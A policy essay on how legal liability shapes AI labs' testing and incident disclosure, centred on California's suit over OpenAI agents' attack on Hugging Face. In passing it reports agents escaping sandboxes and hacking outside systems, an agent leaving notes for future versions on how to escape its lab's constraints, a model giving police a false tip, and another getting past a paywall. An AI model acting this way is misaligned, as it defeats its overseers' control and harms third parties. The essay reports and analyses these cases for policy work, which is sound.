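The week before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model gave police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law.

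The reply is a weak legal defence, because a misleading assurance is still misleading if competitors have the same problem. The state could also have sued OpenAI because its agents' attack was so severe. OpenAI describes the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* as the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. The reply works better as a criticism of the state's enforcement policy, because other labs can't easily tell whether the lawsuit was prompted by the unusual severity of the attack or by the unusual amount OpenAI has published about it.

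Bonta says OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. He wrote in his newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the complaint similarly concerns "deficient safety procedures", testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements. On this account, OpenAI did wrong in its testing and its assurances, and the disclosures are only evidence. Neither claim makes it illegal to publish an incident, and the state says it wants more transparency.

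This distinction is legally sound, but it may not reassure a company deciding what to publish. If a report helps the other side win, the company pays the same amount whether the report itself was the offence or only evidence of one.

### Which facts would have come out anyway?

Much of the state's case did not depend on OpenAI's candour. Hugging Face detected the attack, shut it down and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It also published its own account. There was also outside evidence that OpenAI's models were good at hacking. In May, the researchers who built ExploitGym had reported that GPT-5.5 solved 120 of its 898 tasks, second only to the 157 solved by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as Willison notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

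Journalists uncovered some of the warning signs. The letter from the 15 states quotes press reports about an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Other reports described disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and staff who sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data. The states had this information three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report.

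Only OpenAI knew certain other facts, such as the on-call responders' advice in June that the test could continue. OpenAI also disclosed in the technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Engineers can use this finding to design better tests, but a plaintiff can also use it to argue that an effective precaution already existed and OpenAI chose to run the tests without it.

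OpenAI could not have counted on keeping these facts secret, because the state can issue subpoenas and use discovery. The technical report probably made the case quicker to build and may have made it stronger, but a known attack by OpenAI's agents would very likely have led to an investigation anyway. Publishing can also help a defendant. A California judge setting a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law considers, among other factors, how wilful and persistent the misconduct was, and a company that investigated itself in public can cite that investigation on both points.

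A lab has more to gain from silence when nobody else has noticed the incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosure costs $10 million in legal fees and penalties, while hiding the incident costs $30 million if the truth comes out. Silence then costs less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, where a skilled victim had detailed logs, that chance might be 90%, so silence would cost $27 million on average. If an agent left its sandbox for an hour and touched nothing, the chance might be 2%, and silence would cost $600,000 on average. The lab would save money by saying nothing even if disclosing this near miss cost only $1 million. The example illustrates why liability is more likely to discourage labs from disclosing near misses than from admitting attacks that a victim has already discovered.

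Limited evidence suggests that disclosure alone does not lead to a lawsuit by the state. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes, and California's suit names neither, although their escapes may have done less damage.

Plaintiffs can also use statements that don't concern any incident. The nonprofits' complaint relies partly on general statements about AI by the companies and their leaders. It cites Elon Musk's remark that developing AI is like "summoning the demon" and Anthropic's warning, in a filing for its planned share offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose material risks, so Anthropic could not safely have omitted a risk it considered material.

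### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

The state treats the gap as evidence of concealment. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Some of the incidents outside the Hugging Face attack were serious. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the complaint describes agents reaching employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. If OpenAI hid incidents like these, the lawsuit punishes it for failing to disclose them, and other labs should respond by publishing more.

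The gap could also come from ordinary selection. OpenAI's framework is voluntary and specifies which kinds of examples the company will report. OpenAI may have judged many of the remaining incidents trivial, repetitive or not yet ready to publish. The two numbers may also measure different things, since one public report could cover several losses of control. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, so it may have told the people affected by an incident even if it left that incident off the public list. On this reading, OpenAI kept a fuller internal record than it published, as most companies with an incident log do.

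Another possibility is that OpenAI's lawyers held reports back because they expected litigation. The company had known since 3 August that 15 states might sue. If so, legal exposure caused the gap, and the lawsuit would probably widen it.

A court couldn't tell from the totals which reading is right. It would need to know when each unpublished incident happened, how serious it was and why OpenAI didn't publish it. If OpenAI withheld mostly minor incidents, the allegation of concealment would be much weaker. If it withheld serious ones only after the states' letter arrived, that would be good evidence of a chilling effect.

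If OpenAI had published all the incidents, the state could not have made its allegation about the gap, but it would have had more than 50 further incidents to cite. The state can quote a total only because OpenAI recorded its losses of control and told investigators how many there were. A lab that logged only the escapes that affected another company would have had fewer to report. Lying to investigators would be far riskier than admitting to 80 incidents, so the temptation for other labs is to define an incident narrowly or to look for fewer of them.

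### What SB 53 keeps confidential

SB 53 partly protects the reports it requires from disclosure. Critical safety incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't use that act to obtain them. The same exemption covers the summaries of internal-use risk that the largest developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff who need them. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents.

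Incident reports are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The attorney general also enforces SB 53, so a developer should assume that a report could reach the office that is now suing OpenAI.

SB 53 does not stop anyone from using a report in court, unlike some of the laws that protect safety reports in other industries. The Public Records Act exemption doesn't limit discovery, so a plaintiff can ask the developer for its copy. The state might withhold its copy under a California privilege for official information received in confidence. But that privilege belongs to the agency, so the developer can't use it to withhold its own files.

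The reports are short, but they could be valuable evidence. They give the date of the incident, and the 15-day deadline runs from its discovery, so a report helps to establish when the developer knew. The developer also has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For a loss of control, the developer must state that it lost control of a model and that somebody died or was injured as a result, both of which a plaintiff would otherwise have to prove.

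The act's confidentiality provisions did not help OpenAI with the Hugging Face attack, because they do not cover what a company publishes on its own website. A developer that privately warned the Office of Emergency Services about a similar event might not be protected either, because the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a court might decide that it excludes voluntary reports of less serious events.

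## Does finding a risk increase a lab's liability?

Finding a risk usually increases a lab's liability only if the lab then fails to deal with it. A lab that fixes a flaw it finds may prevent an accident, and if somebody sues anyway, it can use its records to show that it took care. But the lab has to decide whether to look for risks before it knows what it will find or what a fix will cost, and at that point not looking can have the lower expected cost.

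### What a written warning proves

In the earlier example of the agent that deleted backups, the red-teamer's message helped the patient prove foreseeability and actual knowledge. Such warnings matter even more for punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and its definition of malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company can't consciously disregard a danger that nobody there knew about. The code also requires proof that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing or approved it, so a red-teamer's message weakens the company's defense most once it has reached somebody senior.

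The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the plaintiffs presented evidence that managers knew of cheap fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award. The crash tests were good engineering practice, but they became damaging evidence when Ford sold the car without the fixes. If Ford had never run them, Grimshaw could still have argued that the design was defective, but he would have struggled to prove conscious disregard.

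### The 6D effect

In *The 6D effect*, Stephen Casper (2023) argues that a single email warning of a danger can make a company more cautious, because its managers know that a plaintiff could later obtain it. "6D" stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Casper thinks the effect is especially strong when the warning comes from an employee.

Casper gives three examples, and the Pinto case is the strongest. The second is the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people after the company managing the building ignored fire safety warnings. The litigation settled, so no court decided how much the warnings mattered. The third, *Hardwick v. 3M*, concerned the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS. A federal appeals court ordered that case dismissed in November 2023 because the plaintiff could not trace the chemicals in his blood to any particular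 manufacturer, though Casper describes it as a ruling against a company that had known of the risks since the 1970s.

Proof that a lab knew of a risk is little use to a plaintiff who can't prove causation, which may often be hard to prove when AI is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was.

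Casper also picked cases in which companies ignored warnings and ended up in court. When managers fix a problem after an email warning, there is usually no accident and no lawsuit, so a list of lawsuits can't show how often warnings work.

Companies can also learn the opposite lesson and avoid creating such emails. Casper quotes legal guidance on "safe communication" that warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design problem may later "implicate the company with notice". He calls this advice "very shady". He wants employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and he wants AI developers to adopt explicit policies of documenting every discussion of risk. He doesn't estimate how many companies avoid written warnings, but other researchers have studied how lawyers influence safety records.

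Both lessons can be right, because they apply to different decisions. An engineer who has already noticed a danger can send an email without asking anyone, and from then on the managers have a legal reason to act. But a test that takes six engineers a month needs a budget, which the managers can refuse to approve. The 6D effect should therefore work better for dangers that employees notice in their ordinary work than for dangers that a lab would find only through an expensive search.

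### An illustrative example

The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that a company paying for all the harm it causes will buy information about risk whenever that information is worth more to society than it costs. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only when a court finds it careless, so it may not buy that information. If the court judges its precautions only by what it knew, not what it should have found out, the company can save money by not finding out. This matters because negligence is the dominant rule, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

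Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a hazard. If the hazard exists and the lab doesn't fix it, it has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A test that would reveal the hazard costs $1 million, and a fix that would remove it costs $30 million. If the harm occurs, there is a 10% chance that a court makes the lab pay for it if the lab didn't know about the hazard, and a 60% chance if it did. All these numbers are invented.

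The expected harm from an untested model is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $20 million. The lab has three options:

- If it doesn't test, it expects to pay a tenth of that harm, or $2 million.
- If it tests and fixes what it finds, it pays $1 million for the test and has a 0.2 chance of paying $30 million for the fix, which comes to $7 million on average.
- If it tests and doesn't fix what it finds, it pays $1 million for the test and expects to pay 0.6 of the harm, which comes to $13 million.

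Not testing is the cheapest option for the lab. But society would be $13 million better off on average if the lab tested and fixed the hazard, because this would prevent $20 million of harm at a cost of $7 million.

A legislature could try to change the lab's choice by changing either probability of liability. The table shows the lab's expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Liability if the lab didn't know | Liability if it knew | Don't test | Test and fix | Test, don't fix |
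|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Leniency for known risks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| More liability for untested risks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Strict liability | 1 | 1 | 20 | 7 | 21 |

Reducing a lab's liability for known hazards doesn't give it a financial reason to test. Even if the lab pays no more for a known hazard than for an unknown one, it still expects to pay $2 million if it doesn't test and $3 million if it tests and ignores the result. Leniency also removes the financial reason to fix a hazard the lab has found. The expected harm is then $100 million. If the lab is liable for 60% of that, it would rather spend $30 million on the fix than expect to pay $60 million in liability. If it is liable for only 10%, it expects to pay $10 million, so it would leave the hazard in place even if the test were free.

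Raising liability for untested risks gives the lab a financial reason to test once the probability of being held liable exceeds 0.35. At that probability, the expected liability (0.35 × $20 million) equals the $7 million cost of testing and fixing. Strict liability works for the same reason. The table assumes that under strict liability every victim sues and proves causation, but the lab would still test if only two in five did.

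In this example, the lab avoids the test because it expects to pay little for harm from untested risks, and a bad result would commit it to an expensive fix. The extra liability for known risks doesn't affect a lab that removes every hazard it finds, but fixes for AI models are usually imperfect. If the fix removed only 80% of the danger, $4 million of expected harm would remain. The lab would expect to pay 0.6 of that, so testing and fixing would cost $9.4 million, and liability for untested risks would have to exceed 0.47 before the lab would test. A court might be more lenient with a lab that had tried to fix the hazard, which would lower the threshold.

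The model also leaves out several reasons to test. An accident damages a lab's reputation whether or not the lab knew about the danger. If an accident would cost the lab more than $250 million in lost business, not testing would cost it more than $7 million on average, so it would test under the original rule. Staff and managers may also not want to hurt anyone, and a test can improve the product. A lab may have little choice about testing for the hazards that statutes and safety frameworks cover.

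The example also omits factors that make testing less attractive. If the lab had only $200 million to pay damages with, it would expect to pay at most $4 million for an untested hazard, so even strict liability wouldn't give it a financial reason to spend $7 million. A fix may also delay a release while competitors go ahead, and the delay can cost far more than the engineering.

Insurance can discourage testing too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* finds that when companies can buy liability insurance, they may be better off not learning about a risk, under negligence and even under strict liability. Suppose nobody can fix the hazard in the example. Under strict liability, an insurer that knows only the average risk would charge about $20 million. If the lab tested first and had to share the result, it would pay either nothing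 or $100 million. The average is the same, but a lab that dislikes financial risk might skip the test to keep its bill predictable. An insurer could change this by requiring tests, as some proposals for AI insurance would.

### When the law treats ignorance as knowledge

How much these incentives matter in practice depends on how often courts hold labs liable for risks they didn't know about. The main doctrine that makes this more likely is constructive knowledge, which covers what a company should have known. A lab that skips a test all its competitors run is in a weak legal position, because courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry customs as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

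A lab can't always defend itself by showing that no other lab tests either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the negligence formula, ruled against the tugs' owner even though most tugs didn't carry receivers, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. With a working receiver, the crews would have heard warnings of the storm that sank the barges, so the court was in effect punishing the owner for failing to buy information.

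American courts often say that manufacturers have a duty to test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they must test their products. But a plaintiff still has to show that the missing test would have made a difference. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeal court refused to recognise an independent duty to carry out long-term tests, because the link to the plaintiff's injury would depend on the results of tests that nobody had run.

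This limit could matter a lot for AI. If a lab skipped a standard test that reliably catches a known flaw, the plaintiff's experts may be able to run it on the same model and show the jury what the lab would have seen. But if the lab skipped open-ended red teaming, nobody can say whether its staff would have found a prompt that exposed the flaw.

Courts can also punish wilful blindness, which is when someone deliberately avoids confirming what they already suspect. Under the test the U.S. Supreme Court set out in the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge.

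Under that test, a lab that cancels an evaluation because the first runs look alarming faces serious legal risk. A lab that never started the evaluation because it was expensive probably doesn't, since it may have had no strong suspicion. Proving suspicion also usually takes documents or witnesses, so the doctrine is easier to apply to companies that stop an evaluation partway than to those that never start one.

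Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure and improve its access to insurance. This is plausible for a lab that tests and fixes what it finds, since its records would show jurors that it was careful. The argument is much less reassuring for a lab that has found a problem it can't fully fix and wants to release the model anyway.

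### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court, the first suit any state had brought against the company. The suit accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, while failing to warn users that it could be dangerous, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Knowledge is central to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), in which the state says that OpenAI pursued the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Evidence that he ignored internal warnings would help the state most with these claims, because recklessness usually depends on what a person was aware of.

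But the state is also suing under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, where ignorance helps a company much less. The act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that advertises a product as safe without checking could therefore owe the same penalty as one that checked and lied. In the worked example, a rule like this raises the lower probability of liability, bringing it closer to the higher one.

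Florida's complaint also quotes a private diary in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 about turning the nonprofit into a business, adding that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Brockman had to read entries from the diary to a jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, weeks before Florida used it in this consumer safety case. The quoted entry does not concern any hazard, but it helps the state argue that OpenAI put profit first. A policy against putting safety warnings in email would not have prevented its use in court.

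### The Tumbler Ridge litigation

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are a closer test, because OpenAI had found a warning sign and decided against telling the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", a phrase quoted in one of the lawsuits, and banned it in June 2025. She later opened a second account. According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police at the time but didn't, and that it contacted them after the attack.

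Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco in April and another 30 in September, according to The New York Times (2026). They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that in the April suits they also call ChatGPT dangerously defective. The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges safety staff recommended contacting the police, but Altman and other leaders overruled them. In their September suits, the families instead blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a political strategist. OpenAI denies the families' claims, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

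The province's account of the internal debate at OpenAI comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. They could have described the debate even if nobody had written anything down, so moving safety discussions to the phone doesn't necessarily keep them secret.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, and an unredacted version of its motion became public on 7 December. OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. In particular, it says it doesn't have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The motion was still pending in early December, as was OpenAI's separate request to send the cases to Canada. In that request, OpenAI argues that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, beyond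 a California court's subpoena power, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

If the court accepts the argument about duty, what OpenAI knew may not matter much for the claim that it should have warned the police. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime, even if they foresee it. The exception for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect potential victims if they recognise the danger or should have recognised it. The state legislature later limited the duty to warn to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat.

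A duty of this kind could discourage monitoring. If it applied only to companies whose staff had read a threat, a company could avoid it by not employing anyone to read flagged chats. If a threat typed to a chatbot counted as communicated to the company, the duty would apply whether or not staff read it, and the company would have a reason to monitor chats.

In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The second argument is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had discussed calling the police. Monitoring has weakened that defence, which could matter most for the claim of aiding and abetting, because California courts generally require actual knowledge for that,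 and constructive knowledge isn't enough.

After an attack, a flagged account looks like stronger evidence of foreseeability than it is. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and two of them later attack somebody. If it reported every banned user to the police, 99.98% of its reports would concern people who were never going to attack anyone, and some of those people might face armed police because they had written a violent short story. A jury would see only the file of one of the two attackers. The plaintiffs answer that safety staff had singled out this account and recommended calling the police. If they can prove that, the comparison with thousands of routine bans becomes much less persuasive.

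OpenAI's records also help its defence. The company says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer model's safer answers. OpenAI could not have made these claims without the chat logs. The plaintiffs use the same logs to allege that ChatGPT made the attack easier, and OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the logs selectively.

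OpenAI had asked the court to keep the quoted chats secret. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them in full. She allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for references to third parties. She has not yet decided whether to seal the complete logs.

The plaintiffs also have to prove that a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later, which depends on how the Canadian police would have responded. Altman wrote in a public letter that he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". If OpenAI had never monitored the account, it would have had no ban, no internal debate and no specific failure to apologise for. The plaintiffs could still have sued over the chatbot's answers, but without their best evidence that somebody at the company saw the danger. The police would have known no more than they did, and the attacker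 could have kept her first account.

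## Do legal concerns change how incidents are investigated and recorded?

Legal concerns do change how cybersecurity incidents are investigated and recorded. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, and found that the lawyers who run breach investigations often tell the investigators not to write a final report. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI labs, so evidence about labs has to come from individual cases and from asking how closely their situation resembles the one in cybersecurity.

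### What lawyers keep out of breach reports

Of the 69 people interviewed, 23 were lawyers. All 23 said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

When lawyers do allow a report, they usually edit it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

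Lawyers worry most about recommendations. If investigators propose nine fixes, the company makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next breach, a plaintiff can use the list to help show negligence. Many lawyers therefore want investigators to give their advice orally. That works badly for detailed advice, and one investigator said he would not read 7,000 internet addresses aloud. The employee who hears the advice may also leave before the company has acted on it, and IT directors lose a document they could have used to ask for a bigger budget.

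The worse a finding is, the less likely anyone is to write it down. One lawyer said some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". As a result, a company can have thorough records of the attacks its defences handled well but almost none of the failures it most needs to understand.

The lawyers had some good reasons for caution. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that the attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach had started earlier. Lawyers also complained that some recommendations were sales pitches, copied from one client's report to the next. These problems justify editing a report, but not going without one.

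### How much the interviews can establish

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators from 65% of the cybersecurity firms with similar ties. They didn't interview companies' own general counsel, who might have described more cases in which engineers kept control. They took notes instead of recording the calls because recording made people uncomfortable. They later sent everyone a summary to check and made only minor changes in response.

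Interviews like these can show how a practice works and that people across the trade recognise it, but not what share of breaches go undocumented, as the researchers acknowledge. The interviewees also had their own interests, since investigators sell reports and lawyers who stress privilege keep control of the work. But the lawyers openly described the practice even though it doesn't flatter them, so it is hard to dismiss as the investigators' grievance. Lawyers are also commonly involved in investigations. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

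The evidence that this makes anyone less secure is weaker. Investigators believed it did, and their reasons are plausible, but the study didn't compare later breaches at companies with and without a written report.

### How an engineering report becomes legal advice

Attorney-client privilege can cover consultants whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. A company that wants to use these rules after a breach typically proceeds as follows:

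1. It calls an outside law firm, sometimes through the emergency number on its insurance policy.
2. The law firm hires the investigators, usually under a three-way contract stating that they are helping it give legal advice. Many lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the company, because a court is then less likely to see the investigation as ordinary business. These investigators have to learn the company's network while the attack may still be going on.
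3. The findings go to the lawyers, who decide whether to have them written up. Some lawyers write their own summary for the company, because a court is more likely to protect a lawyer's memo.
4. The lawyers share the conclusions with a small group of decision-makers. Engineers who know the systems best may join a call to answer questions and then have to leave it.

The people who have to repair the system may hear about the findings only from a lawyer who doesn't fully understand them. Investigators and insurers both compared this process to a game of telephone.

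Involving a law firm in an investigation doesn't always keep the report out of court. In 2019, the American bank Capital One discovered a breach that exposed the data of about 100 million people in the United States. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the cybersecurity company Mandiant, which sent its report to the lawyers first. When customers sued, Capital One argued that the report was protected work product. In June 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*.

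Everyone agreed that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant started work, but they disagreed about whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without them. Capital One couldn't show that the report would have been different. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant to investigate any breach and report on it. The new agreement covered the same services, but Mandiant now answered to Debevoise. A later addition to the agreement didn't change the judge's mind. The bank had paid Mandiant from an existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only afterwards relabelled those payments as legal expenses.

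Trenga also considered who had received the report, because this helped show why the bank wanted it. The bank had sent it to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Sharing a report with people who can use it can therefore weaken the claim that it is legal work.

Capital One objected that the decision would encourage companies to hire unfamiliar investigators or to stop keeping any on retainer. The judge answered that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. The retailer Target protected one report this way after its 2013 breach, while a separate investigation served its business needs. But the payment card companies had required the separate investigation anyway. None of the lawyers in the privilege study ran two investigations in parallel, mainly because of the cost.

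Many companies responded to the Capital One ruling by putting less in writing. The day after it, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) suggested that clients consider whether they needed a report at all and, if they did, limit who outside the legal department saw it. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and no more than 25% did afterwards. The customers suing Capital One got a useful document, but plaintiffs in later cases may have had fewer documents to request.

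### Google's deleted chats

Legal caution can also affect everyday messages. Google set many of its employees' internal chats to disappear after 24 hours. When the game company Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google had to preserve relevant evidence, but it left employees to decide which chats to save. In March 2023, federal judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chat evidence out of the litigation. He later allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

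Google maintained that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence. In the US government's separate case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta decided in August 2024 that he didn't need to impose sanctions, but criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

Both cases were about competition, and neither judge found that Google had deleted safety warnings. But an automatic deletion setting removes messages whatever their subject, so an AI lab that used one would also lose a tester's offhand remark about strange model behaviour.

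### Meta's research on young users

The allegations against Meta are closer to AI safety because they concern the company's own research into harm. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of breaking consumer protection law. The documents Meta handed over included four in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Meta asked for those four back, saying they were privileged.

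In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described four documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* According to two of them, lawyers had advised researchers to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms because it could create risk in lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw on Meta's platforms.

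Williams ordered Meta to produce all four under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or, as she applied it, similar misconduct. She found probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. Meta disagreed, describing the exchanges as routine discussions with lawyers and saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

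Judges elsewhere have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users, as Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. These were apparently the same four documents. The District of Columbia's appeal court left Williams's orders in place in July, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). But Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, which requires a clear and indisputable error, so the refusal doesn't mean that the court agreed with her.

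Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang upheld privilege for messages in which Meta's in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck. This approach works well when drafts survive, because investigators can compare them and see what changed without reading the legal advice, but it doesn't help when a company never started a study.

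Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages before Williams, so there is fairly good evidence that researchers received this kind of advice. There is much less evidence about how often they received it or whether they followed it. Williams considered only four documents, which the District had flagged because they appeared to contain communications with lawyers.

The advice may be ordinary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supported Meta's appeal, cites a guide for in-house lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". The guide supports the argument that Williams's ruling threatens routine legal work. It also suggests that lawyers at other companies try to influence what employees write.

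### What is known about AI labs

There is very little direct evidence from AI labs. Court records about AI developers mostly concern other subjects. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, for example, authors suing over pirated books disputed Meta's claims that some records were privileged. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to protect an entry in which an employee changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", because he wasn't a lawyer and was only applying a business policy. The ruling shows that a legal label isn't enough to make a record privileged, but it doesn't show how labs investigate dangerous model behaviour.

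In the best-documented example, legal risk does not seem to have prevented detailed disclosure. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack 23 days after the 15 states demanded in writing that it preserve evidence. A cautious breach lawyer would have objected to much of the content. OpenAI said its agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. It also reported that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. These findings help engineers understand what drives the behaviour, but a plaintiff could also use them to argue that OpenAI set up the test badly.

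Forlini (2026) noted in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the prompt, the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. It also contained no code and none of the agents' real messages to each other, only a hypothetical example. Hugging Face's own account was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Without the prompt, outside researchers can't easily check whether the instructions encouraged the agents to break the rules, or repeat the test with different wording.

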